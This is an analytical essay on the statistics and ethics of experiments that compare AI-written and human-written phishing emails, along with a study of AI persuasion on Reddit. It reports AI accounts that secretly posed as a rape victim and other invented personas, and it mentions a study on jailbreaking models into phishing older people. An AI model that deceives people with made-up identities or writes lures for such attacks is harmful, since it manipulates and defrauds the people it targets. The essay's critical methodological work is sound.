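The tailored emails allow a much better comparison. The team chose the expert's 100 targets at random from the people with public information, and the expert and the tool worked from the same kind of web pages and the same list of senders. The expert's emails got 2.3 times as many clicks as the AI's, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

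The result still comes from only one author and one tool. With 99 emails delivered, the expert's true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. This range accounts only for chance in who received the emails, and another expert might do much better or worse.

The AI consisted of small open models that the team could run on its own hardware. The expert read the web pages directly, whereas the model that wrote the emails was given only another model's summary. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, so some of the gap probably arose before the AI began to write. Czybik and colleagues treat the expert's result as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, but the expert had only seven minutes per target, and other people or models could do better.

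The choice of models also complicates the estimate for tailoring. GPT-4o wrote the generic email, while Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 wrote the tailored ones after extra training on examples from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o writes better emails, the ratio of 1.5 between the AI's two kinds of email understates what tailoring adds. The expert's tailored emails did 4.9 times as well as the human-written generic email, so tailoring may add far more when an expert does it, but the password topic and the small numbers make that figure very uncertain too.

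The experiment therefore supports a moderate effect of automated tailoring, probably closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it, though some of the increase may be due to topic. It provides no evidence that people click more because an AI wrote the email, and among tailored emails, the AI's did worse than the expert's. An attacker might still choose the AI, because it produced 3,310 emails for about $0.03 each, while the expert, at seven minutes per email, would have needed 386 hours to write that many.

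## How many people and messages does a fair comparison need?

In the Braunschweig experiment, more than 3,600 employees received one of two generic emails, one written by a model and the other by a person. However many people receive them, the clicks can only show which of those two emails works better, not whether models generally write more effective emails than people.

A fair comparison of AI and human authors needs a sample of people and a sample of lures. Adding people gives a more precise measure of how well a particular lure works, while adding lures helps show whether that lure is typical of its author. What counts as the sample size depends on the question. Hydari and colleagues analysed university logs in which thousands of employees got an average of about ten emails each, drawn from 17 lures. The sample size for estimating how often staff click is closer to the number of employees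 than to the number of emails, because a careless person may click on several. The sample size for finding out which kinds of lure work best is the number of lures, 17.

People usually focus on the number of participants. Czybik and colleagues list three earlier experiments on AI phishing with more than 9,000 recipients each, and note that this research has relied on fixed email templates. The largest, by Weinz and others, had 36,699 participants in organisations of various sizes and found click rates above 30%, particularly in the smaller companies. A large total doesn't make the click rate in a small company reliable. If 20 people receive an email and six click, the click rate is 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

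### IBM's two emails

In 2023, professional social engineers at IBM competed against ChatGPT at writing phishing emails. They sent one email by each to separate groups of more than 800 employees at a healthcare company. The click rate was 14% for the human email and 11% for ChatGPT's, according to TechRepublic (2023). IBM declared a narrow victory for the humans.

To see how much of the 3-point gap could be chance, we need its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if different employees had happened to land in each group. For two click rates p₁ and p₂, with n₁ and n₂ recipients, the formula is:

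√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With 800 people per group, the standard error of the gap is 1.65 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, so it runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points. The human email may have been much better than ChatGPT's or very slightly worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap as large as the measured one, IBM would have needed about 1,900 people per group.

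The emails had little in common, a larger problem that more recipients would not have solved. The human email invited staff to answer a survey about a real wellness programme, which the team had found by reading the company's blog and employee reviews. ChatGPT's email was about career advancement, a topic it had picked as a concern of healthcare workers in general. The human email also addressed recipients by name and had a much shorter subject line. IBM attributes the result partly to these differences, so the test measures the effect of researching a company more than the effect of who writes the email.

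The test also sampled only one workplace. Three organisations had agreed to take part, but two withdrew after seeing the emails because they expected too many staff to click.

### How much do lures vary?

Some lures work noticeably better than others, so one pair of emails is probably not enough. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. The experiment was designed to test training, and its 19,789 employees received different subsets of ten lures.

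Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Even an email about enrolling for benefits, which the researchers put in the same category as the vacation email, had a click rate of only 7.6%. The training lowered click rates by an average of 1.7 percentage points, so the choice of lure mattered far more.

If someone picked two of these ten lures at random and labelled one "AI" and the other "human", the gap between them would average 11 points. Of the 45 possible pairs, 34 differ by more than the 3 points that separated IBM's emails, so a gap like IBM's is unremarkable even when authorship has no effect.

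These data also give a rough idea of how many lures a study needs. The ten click rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If lures by AI and by humans both vary this much, a study with k unrelated lures per author has a margin of error of about 1.96 × 10 × √(2/k) points, even with unlimited recipients:

| Lures per author | Margin of error on the AI–human gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±28 points |
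| 4 | ±14 points |
| 10 | ±9 points |
| 25 | ±6 points |
| 85 | ±3 points |

The figures are approximate, especially in the top rows, because click rates can't fall below zero and ten lures are a small sample. Lures on a single topic would probably vary less.

Studies can feasibly use dozens of lures. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a company sent its staff one simulated phishing email a month for a year, more than 13,000 in total, using at least 27 templates. An AI tool can produce many more lures. The Braunschweig tool wrote a different email for each of 3,310 people, but it used the same set of instructions for all of them, so the emails are a large sample of one tool's output, not of AI phishing in general.

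### Rating a lure's difficulty

Researchers can use fewer lures if the AI-written and human-written ones are equally hard to spot, apart from any effect of who wrote them. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), in *A Phish Scale*, proposed a way to rate this difficulty. They wrote for security managers who had to explain why click rates weren't falling, and argued that managers should expect the rates to vary with the difficulty of the email. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, turned the method into step-by-step instructions.

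The rater begins by counting cues, the features that might reveal that an email is phishing. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, generic greetings and false urgency. Every instance counts, so five spelling mistakes are five cues. Up to 8 cues is "few", 9 to 14 is "some" and 15 or more is "many".

Next, the rater scores premise alignment, meaning how well the story fits the recipients' work. The score rises if the email mimics a workplace process, is relevant to people's jobs, fits with current events, or makes people worry about what will happen if they don't click. It falls if staff have had training or warnings about this sort of email. The rater gives each of these five elements 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points, then adds up the first four and subtracts the fifth. A total of 10 or less is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium and 18 or more is strong.

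A table then combines the number of cues and the alignment into a difficulty rating. For example, an email about a change to holiday booking might have five cues and score 6, 6, 4 and 2 on the first four elements and 2 on the fifth. Subtracting the fifth score from the sum of the others gives an alignment of 18 − 2 = 16, which is medium. With so few cues and medium alignment, the email is "very difficult" to detect. With 15 cues and the same story, it would be "moderately difficult".

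It makes sense to match AI and human lures on premise alignment, because a better-fitting story would otherwise be a confound. Matching them on cues, the other half of the scale, could hide a real effect. If AI gets more clicks because it makes fewer spelling mistakes, comparing only AI and human emails with the same number of mistakes removes the advantage the study is meant to measure. It would be better to report the cue counts alongside the click rates.

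The ratings also involve judgement, particularly for alignment, so the raters shouldn't know who wrote each email. The categories are so broad that Ho and colleagues' emails about benefits enrolment and vacation policy might well get the same rating, although one drew four times as many clicks as the other.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equally effective"

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as large, conventionally less than 5% of the time. When a result isn't significant, the real difference may be small, or the study may have been too small to detect it.

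In an extreme case, the AI and expert emails of Heiding and colleagues tied at 54% with 25 people per group. The 95% interval for the difference is about ±28 points. With groups of this size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 35 points or more, such as 54% against 89%.

To show that two emails are equally effective, researchers have to choose an equivalence margin before they see the data. The margin is the largest difference they would still count as "the same". They then test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

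If both emails have the same true click rate p and the margin is m, the number of recipients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%, and the 1.282 gives the study an 80% chance of success. With a click rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, the answer is about 1,700 people per group. Other click rates and margins give very different numbers:

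| True click rate | Equivalence margin | Recipients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 points | 1,700 |
| 10% | 1 point | 15,400 |
| 54% | 10 points | 430 |
| 54% | 3 points | 4,700 |
| 2.5% | 0.5 points | 16,700 |

These are minimum figures because they assume that the two emails have exactly the same true click rate. If the true rates are 10% and 11%, showing equivalence within 3 points takes about 2,900 people per group. Showing only that AI is no worse than a human takes fewer people, because researchers only have to rule out a gap in one direction. At a 10% click rate and a 3-point margin, about 1,200 people per group would be enough.

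The equivalence margin has to suit the click rate. A margin of three percentage points may be reasonable when the click rate is 10%, but at 2.5% it would let researchers call two emails equivalent even if one got twice as many clicks.

Ho and colleagues planned their sample in a similar way, but to detect a difference rather than rule one out. They calculated that 2,095 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, and their groups were larger.

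### Six emails at a university

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees of a large public university, a sample large enough to test equivalence. The emails imitated lateral phishing, in which an attacker writes from a compromised account inside the organisation.

The design avoided the main flaw in IBM's. A communications professional and GPT-4 received the same instructions for each of three topics. The team then edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency, while trying to preserve the writing style. The editing made the comparison cleaner, but it may also have removed some of the professional's better ideas.

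| Topic | Human email, clicks | AI email, clicks | AI minus human, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) | −0.3 (−3.3 to 2.6) |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.7) |
| Job offer | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| All three | 508 of 4,652 (10.9%) | 544 of 4,477 (12.2%) | 1.2 (−0.1 to 2.5) |

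Bethany and colleagues conclude that the AI's emails are "as effective as" the professional's. They tested for a difference, not for equivalence, but their data support the claim in a limited sense. The overall interval runs from −0.1 to 2.5 points, so a gap of more than 3 points is unlikely for these six emails taken together. One of their tables marks the overall difference in clicks as significant, but the test statistic is 1.84, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

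In the smaller subgroup of staff who supervise others, 71 of 702 people clicked on the human's emails and 87 of 684 on the AI's. The interval for the difference in click rates is about −0.7 to 6.0 points. It includes zero, as in the full study, but is wide enough that the AI's emails could have gotten nearly 60% more clicks. Unlike the full study, the subgroup therefore doesn't provide evidence that the two sets of emails perform similarly.

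All these intervals account only for chance in who received each email. The result might have been different with other topics, since the AI had a clear lead on the eclipse email and almost none on the other two. If we treat the three topics as a sample of all the topics the team could have chosen, the average gap is still 1.2 points, but the interval widens to between −4.1 and 6.6. On that basis, the study can't show equivalence within 3 points for lateral phishing in general, even with 9,129 recipients.

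Matching the topics still helped a lot. Click rates varied widely between topics, but the gap between authors varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If that standard deviation held across other topics, ten matched pairs would measure the average gap to within about 1.5 points, compared with 9 points for ten unrelated lures per author. Three pairs are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably, so a cautious researcher would use more than ten.

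Adding more lures by the same professional would still show only how that professional compares with GPT-4. A study needs several professionals to generalize about human experts and several models to generalize about AI.

### Did AI overtake humans at Hoxhunt?

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has published the best-known evidence that AI has overtaken human writers. In its 2023 test, Hoxhunt gave its own social engineers and ChatGPT an afternoon to write emails from the same instructions, and sent four pairs of emails to 53,127 people. The human emails had a click rate of 4.2% and ChatGPT's had 2.9%. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports that the order has since reversed:

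| | Human | AI | AI rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 0.69 |
| November 2024 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.91 |
| March 2025 | 2.25% | 2.78% | 1.24 |

Hoxhunt says that AI's performance relative to humans improved by 55%. It reached this figure by adding the AI's 31% deficit in 2023 to its 24% lead in 2025. The ratio of AI's performance to humans' rose by 79%.

However, the AI's click rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023. The order reversed because the click rate for human emails fell by nearly half. If the human rate had stayed at 4.2%, the AI's would still have been a third lower. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) interprets the fall as people getting better at spotting human-written phishing, and notes that everyone tested had been through Hoxhunt's training.

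Hoxhunt argues that the comparison between AI and humans matters more than either rate alone. This is right in principle, because if training makes everyone more careful, both rates should fall, and an AI whose rate holds steady must be writing better emails. But the argument works only if similar people receive both kinds of email and the human side of the comparison stays the same. Hoxhunt's 2025 report doesn't explain how the company assigned users to the two groups, and it omits the number of human-written emails and the number of different lures among them.

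Several things besides better models could have contributed to the reversal. In 2023, ChatGPT worked from the same instructions as the humans. By late 2024, Hoxhunt had replaced it with an automated agent that received details about each user, such as their role and country, so some of the gain may come from tailoring. The agent was also used to improve phishing emails that humans had already written. If Hoxhunt counted these as AI emails, the AI's score partly reflects human work.

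Hoxhunt's users had been practising on its simulated attacks, so they may also have learnt to recognise the sort of email its staff write. If so, the agent's emails had the advantage of being new, which could fade as users got used to them. Osterman Research suggests repeating the test after six months and also running it on people trained by other methods.

Hoxhunt also has a commercial interest in the result. It uses the report to advertise the agent as a product and to urge customers to abandon a rival style of training. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check them without the missing details.

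The rise between November 2024 and March 2025 is better evidence of progress, because Hoxhunt used the agent both times and sent 70,000 agent-written emails in each round. The click rate for human-written emails barely changed, while the agent's rose by about a third, from 2.1% to 2.78%. The agent probably improved, but Hoxhunt was continually refining both its prompts and its models, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. To isolate the models' contribution, Hoxhunt would have had to run an old and a new model on the same prompts, against a fixed set of human lures.

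## Who is tested, and what are they told?

Researchers test the people they can reach and have permission to test. Everyone in Hoxhunt's tests had practised on its simulated phishing, and everyone in the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues had volunteered for a study advertised around universities. Criminals instead go after people with money or access to something valuable, or write to every address they can get.

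Sometimes a study deliberately leaves out the most likely targets. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019) sent simulated phishing to 10,929 of the 12,567 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. Most exclusions were for technical reasons, such as missing data, but the team also left out people of very high rank, including the minister and the secretary general, whom an attacker seeking the ministry's secrets might well have targeted first.

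If participants are randomly assigned to AI or human lures, an unusual sample doesn't bias the comparison for the people tested. But the result may not apply to other groups, because they may react more strongly to one of the lures.

### Students, employees and volunteers

Heiding and colleagues recruited participants through flyers on and around campuses and messages to university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or a donation. Of those who signed up, 28% worked or studied in technology and computer science and 25% in life sciences and healthcare. Academics often have a web page about their work, which gives an AI tool plenty to write about. A research invitation that looks normal to them could also look odd to a shop manager.

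Students are also young, and it isn't clear whether that raises or lowers click rates. At the Dutch ministry, employees over 45 were almost 15 percentage points more likely to click than those aged 16 to 25. But in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-running workplace study in which staff clicked on 5.67% of 117,864 simulated phishing emails, 18- and 19-year-olds were by far the most likely to click. People in their fifties were also at higher risk, while those over 60 were among the least likely to click. Researchers therefore can't correct the results from a student sample by assuming that click rates rise or fall with age.

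Employees are closer to the people attackers target, but many work for organisations that test them regularly. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of one company. They found that training made people more careful mainly by reminding them of the threat. Few employees read the teaching material, and a simple deterrent worked as well as the material. Monthly tests therefore serve as a continuing warning to staff, even if nobody announces the next one.

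Volunteers differ from both groups because they chose to take part. Someone who distrusts unsolicited email is unlikely to sign up for a study that promises to send some, so volunteers may be more trusting than average. *Real or bogus* (Chen, YeckehZaare and Zhang, 2018) found that less trusting people made more errors in telling phishing from genuine pages, though some of those errors may have been genuine pages that wary people rejected. Curious people also made more errors, and curiosity is another reason to volunteer. A sample of volunteers could therefore be more or less susceptible to phishing than average.

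*Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) allows a rough check on whether cooperative people behave differently. The researchers sent one of three phishing emails to each of 1,350 students and later asked them to fill in a survey. The last column below covers only the students who did so:

| Email | Clicked, of everyone sent it | Clicked, of those who opened it | Clicked, of those who answered the survey |
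|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal | 45% | 49% | 46% |
| Quadmania | 78% | 83% | 78% |
| DoIT | 42% | 46% | 75% |
| All three | 55% | 59% | 70% |

For two of the three emails, the students who answered the survey clicked about as often as everyone else. Their overall click rate in the bottom row is much higher because of the DoIT email and because nearly half of them had received the Quadmania email, the most successful one. Answering a survey afterwards isn't the same as volunteering beforehand, but the table suggests that selection can matter a lot for one lure and hardly at all for another. If the same is true of volunteers, selection could change the gap between an AI lure and a human one as well as the click rates.

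Papers often don't report enough for readers to judge the sample. *All About Phishing* (Das, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 51 papers on phishing that involved users. Fifteen didn't report how many people took part, and only 14 gave an age range.

### The test on older volunteers

Criminals target older people. The FBI recorded more than 147,000 victims of online fraud aged 60 or over in the United States in 2024, with losses of nearly $4.9 billion. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) cites these figures as a reason for testing AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers.

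The volunteers came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. They agreed to join a behavioural study on emails, and each received one to three messages. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked the link, a rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails. With so few clicks, the true share of people who would click could be from about 6% to 18%. The paper calls the 12 "compromised", although the link led to a page explaining the study and nobody gave away a password.

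All the emails were AI-written, and they fooled 11% of the volunteers. The study can't show whether human-written emails would have worked better or worse, because it didn't test any. They might have fooled 5% of the same volunteers, or 20%.

The study also cannot show that older people are easier to fool, because it had no younger group. Comparing its 11% with the 54% from the 2024 experiment does not show that older people are five times as careful, because the 2024 emails were about each recipient's own work, while this study's emails came from templates.

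The results for individual models are just as hard to interpret. Meta's models got 8 clicks from 91 emails, Grok got 3 from 83 and Claude got 1 from 22, while DeepSeek and GPT got none from 40 and 33. If every model were equally effective, a batch of 33 emails would still get no clicks about one time in five. The emails also used several templates, so differences between models may be due to the templates' different stories.

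Heiding and Lermen think their figure is probably too low, because the volunteers knew they were in a study on emails and got several messages within a few days. Members of a computer club may also know more about online fraud than most people their age. But volunteers who expect emails from a study may click because they assume the messages are safe.

The study shows that some older people click on AI-written phishing emails, and at least one of them had also been reached by real scammers. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked reported nearly losing money to a phishing scam not long before, but the bank declined the transaction.

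### Three kinds of briefing

The sign-up form for the 2024 experiment described the study in detail, but it called the emails that volunteers would receive "targeted marketing emails" and didn't mention that the researchers would record clicks. Heiding and colleagues considered this deception necessary because the word "phishing" would have made people suspicious.

A cover story can affect some lures more than others. The control email, about a paid workshop, looked like the marketing the volunteers had been told to expect, while the AI and expert emails looked more like letters from a researcher. Volunteers may have recognised the workshop email as part of the study and ignored it, or clicked on it to be helpful. In either case, the briefing would account for some of the gap between the groups.

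A week before the first phishing email, TU Braunschweig told its staff that an exercise was coming, without giving exact dates, and sent them links to training material. It also told them to delete suspicious emails and not to click on links even if they thought a message was part of the exercise. The university's administration and staff council had insisted on the briefing.

The civil servants in the Dutch experiment learned about it only when it was over, though a message on the ministry's intranet reminded everyone that the ministry would never ask for their password. This is the closest of the three to a real attack, because criminals don't warn their targets either.

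### How much does a warning change behaviour?

Parsons and colleagues tested the effect of a briefing in *The design of phishing studies* (2015). They asked 117 people to role-play dealing with a set of emails, some genuine and some phishing, and told only half of them that the study was about phishing. The informed half were significantly better at telling the two kinds apart. This is reason to doubt the results of any judgement task that begins by mentioning phishing, but it is weak evidence of how far a warning would reduce clicks in a real inbox.

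Baillon and colleagues divided civil servants into four groups of about 2,700 each. One group got three emails explaining what phishing is, how to recognise it and what to do about it. Another got a simulated phishing email, followed the same day by a note saying it was an imitation. A third got both, and the control group got neither. In December 2015, all four groups received the same phishing email about their mailbox storage limit.

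| What staff had received | Clicked | Gave a password | Gave a password, of those who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32% | 22% | 68% |
| Information | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| Simulated phishing | 24% | 14% | 58% |
| Both | 24% | 13% | 54% |

The click rates here are approximate because they are calculated from the other two columns. Information alone reduced clicks by about a fifth and passwords by about a quarter. The combination reduced clicks by a quarter and passwords by about two-fifths. A briefing can therefore distort results even more in a study that counts passwords than in one that counts clicks.

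Czybik and colleagues cite this experiment to argue that their own warning lowered click rates in Braunschweig. It's reasonable evidence, but the two warnings differed, because nobody at the ministry was told to expect a test. Staff who got the simulated phishing email came closest to being told, since they learned that such emails existed. Baillon and colleagues acknowledge that the email may have worked by making staff think their employer could see who gave away a password.

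An unplanned disclosure at the ministry suggests that news of a test can also affect its results. After the first simulated email, one division posted an online notice that the email was fake, which people in the control group could also read. When the researchers left that division out, the estimated effects of all three treatments grew. One explanation is that the notice had already made the division's control group more careful, although the divisions may have differed in other ways.

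Both experiments show that a briefing changes how people behave. Because neither compared AI lures with human ones, they don't show whether a briefing makes AI lures look better or worse by comparison.

### Do warned participants give a lower bound?

Researchers who warn participants often call their results a lower bound, meaning that a real attack would do at least as well. Czybik and colleagues say this about their click rates. They add that personalisation would probably have an even greater impact without the warning and the university's regular training.

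The claim about click rates is plausible but not certain, because some people click on a suspicious link when they assume it's only an exercise and want to see what happens. The university's instructions to staff suggest that it had thought of this. Researchers should also hope for more than a lower bound. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, call an experiment accurate if it can be argued that its success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on a real attack's.

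The claim about the size of the effect doesn't follow from the claim about click rates. Suppose that without a warning, 12% of people click on a human-written lure and 20% on an AI-written one. The rows below show four ways a warning could lower both rates. All the numbers are invented.

| | Human lure | AI lure | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12% | 20% | 1.7 | 8 points |
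| Warning, case 1 | 4% | 10% | 2.5 | 6 points |
| Warning, case 2 | 6% | 10% | 1.7 | 4 points |
| Warning, case 3 | 6% | 7% | 1.2 | 1 point |
| Warning, case 4 | 2% | 15% | 7.5 | 13 points |

In case 1, the warning reduces clicks on both lures but raises the ratio from 1.7 to 2.5. A headline based on the warned group would therefore exaggerate AI's relative advantage. It would also understate the absolute advantage, because the risk difference falls. In case 4, both measures are too high in the warned group.

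The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let s_A be the share of people who would have clicked on the AI lure and still do so after the warning, and s_H the same share for the human lure. Then:

warned ratio = unwarned ratio × (s_A / s_H)

In case 1, half of the people who would have clicked the AI lure still click it after the warning, but only a third of those who would have clicked the human lure do, so the warning raises the ratio of AI to human clicks by a factor of 1.5. The ratio measured with a warning is a lower bound on the ratio without one only if the warning deters at least as large a share of the AI lure's clickers as of the human lure's.

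Warnings and training teach people to look for familiar signs of phishing, such as a generic greeting or a request to change a password. The briefing in Braunschweig could easily have put more people off the password email than off the tailored academic invitations, in which case the study overstates the ratio between tailored and generic phishing. But a warning could also make people wonder why a stranger knows so much about their work, which would make the tailored emails lose more of their effect. Everyone in Braunschweig got the warning, so the data can't show which effect was larger.

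To find out how much a warning changes the difference in how well two lures work, researchers would have to randomise the briefing as well as the lure, so that some people in each group are warned and others aren't. Measuring that change takes about four times as many people as measuring the difference itself with the same precision.

Warned participants can be the right people to study. Many organisations constantly remind their staff about phishing, and a result from unwarned people could mislead those organisations. Participants should have had about as much warning as the people the result will be applied to, and a notice sent one week before a test is more recent than most.

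### When may researchers deceive people?

A test is most realistic when participants haven't agreed to it. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe a conflict between ethics and accuracy, because protecting participants can change how they see the experiment.

Researchers normally need participants' informed consent, but the rules allow exceptions. The University of Antwerp accepts in its guidance that researchers may have to hide a study's purpose if knowing it would influence people's behaviour. It advises them to explain the purpose in a debriefing at the end, and says they can let participants withdraw if that's still possible. In the United States, federal rules let an ethics board waive consent altogether if the risk is minimal, the study couldn't practicably be done otherwise and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare.

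Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson apply these rules to phishing in a paper quoted on the blog of CAIDA, an internet research centre. They argue that neither deception nor a waiver violates a participant's rights, since there is no absolute right to know the truth. They even question whether debriefing is appropriate when people came across the phishing email in the course of ordinary life. Debriefing can itself do harm, because it tells people they were fooled when they would otherwise never have known. But participants who are never told about a study can't complain about it.

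Under a more cautious position, researchers may deceive participants only if they minimise the risks, keep the data confidential, debrief everyone and let people opt out before the study begins. This protects participants better, but the offer to opt out also warns them about the study, and the most suspicious people are probably the most likely to leave. Those who remain would be more trusting than the full group but also more alert than usual.

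Security researchers also rely on the Menlo Report, an ethical framework for computing and communications research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It builds on the three principles of the 1978 Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Consent falls mainly under respect for persons, while beneficence means weighing harms against benefits. The Menlo Report adds respect for the law and the public interest.

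Czybik and colleagues justify the lack of consent in Braunschweig on grounds of beneficence. The exercise was compulsory, staff would have received generic phishing emails anyway, and the team checked every message and removed four. This is a good argument that the study did little harm, but a weaker answer to the concern about respect for persons, because the usual exercise didn't involve searching the web for information about each employee and feeding the results to a language model.

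Safeguards for participants can conflict. The staff council required anonymous click data so that no manager could punish someone for clicking, but participants then couldn't withdraw their data after the debriefing, because nobody could tell whose clicks were whose. Anonymity also left the team without demographic information, so readers can't check how the sample compares with other workforces.

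Judgement tasks avoid most of these problems. Participants in *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) read printed messages, which made the study less realistic but allowed them to give informed consent.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich did not ask their subjects for consent because they wanted a realistic test. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI-powered accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and nobody on the forum knew that an AI had written them.

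*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, covers 478 posts, each of which the researchers randomly assigned to one of three versions of the AI. Comments earned a delta 17% of the time when the model saw only the post, and 18% when it also had a profile of the poster, including ethnicity and political orientation, that another model had inferred from their posting history. Comments from a version trained to imitate the forum's style earned a delta 9% of the time, and comments by human users did so 3% of the time.

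The researchers had a serious argument for secrecy. Most earlier experiments on AI persuasion used paid participants who knew someone was observing them, and it's doubtful whether such people change their minds as they would in ordinary life. In a message to the forum's moderators, the researchers said disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had reviewed every comment for harm, and that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so.

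The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but this team hadn't. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the effect on the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are talking to other people.

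The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended the project, saying it had yielded important insights and posed minimal risks. Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, says people have to be informed about a study's risks even when they are low. The university's ethics committee had approved the project, but 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, which weren't legally binding. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

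The argument for secrecy may justify hiding that an AI wrote the comments, but it doesn't justify having the AI claim to be a rape victim, since the AI could have argued its case without that claim.

The false identities also weaken the result. An AI that can invent a life story to suit the argument has an advantage over a person who sticks to the truth, so some of the gap between 18% and 3% may be due to lying. To find out what AI adds for a manipulator, the study would have needed a comparison group of people who were equally free to lie.

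The 3% is a weak baseline in other ways too. It covers all the human users who replied directly to a post, however little effort they made, whereas the AI wrote 16 drafts each time and another model picked the best. The researchers dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, because those posts were later deleted. Still, these choices probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if the AI had failed on every deleted post, its overall rate would have been about 7%. With a profile, it also had a higher rate than 98% of the forum's most successful regular users. The effect of the false identities is harder to allow for, because without a full publication, outsiders can't check whether the comments with invented life stories were the ones that changed people's minds.

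## How far is the test from a real attack?

Because of consent rules, many researchers use judgement tasks, which ask people about messages instead of trying to deceive them. Two teams reported three such studies in 2026, one of which made the news.

### Twelve text messages on cards

For *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, published in August 2026, Jerson Francia and colleagues at Brigham Young University tested 25 people. Participants first described their job, their hobbies and something they had recently posted about online. GPT-4 and a pool of 99 students then wrote text messages for them from the same short instructions. Each participant got 12 messages printed on cards, half by GPT-4 and half by students. They sorted the cards from most to least likely to make them click, and marked the point above which they would click.

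Participants put 42 of GPT-4's 150 messages above the mark (28%) and 32 of the students' 150 (21%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.9 percentage points in favour of the students to 16.3 points in favour of GPT-4. The average ranks were almost the same, at 6.41 for GPT-4 and 6.59 for the students. The team concludes that the study shows neither that GPT-4 did better nor that the two were equal. They estimate that a study would need about 100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

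In some ways this comparison is fairer than most. Both sides worked from the same facts and tailored every message, and the result doesn't depend on a single human writer. But the students were novices, and each had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages. The researchers discarded about a third of the students' messages as incomplete or unusable, which helped the human side.

The links probably helped GPT-4. Most of the students (71%) typed a placeholder where the link should go, but only one GPT-4 message had one. The researchers replaced the placeholders with shortened links, which 10 of the 25 participants said they distrusted. A real attacker would have included a link, so some of GPT-4's lead may come from a flaw in the exercise.

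GPT-4's messages were also 41% longer, and participants were more willing to click on longer messages. When the team adjusted for length and topic, the estimated advantage shrank by more than half. But if GPT-4 persuades people partly by writing more, adjusting for length removes some of its real advantage from the estimate.

### How the press reported it

The press coverage that September left out the uncertainty. According to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), AI performed as well as humans and "often exceeded them in deceptiveness". KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* opens with the claim that people are more likely to fall for AI-generated scams. Participants in the study sorted printed cards in front of an interviewer and said what they would do, but both outlets wrote that the AI messages "fooled" people 28% of the time, and the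 Daily Herald added that students sent the messages to participants.

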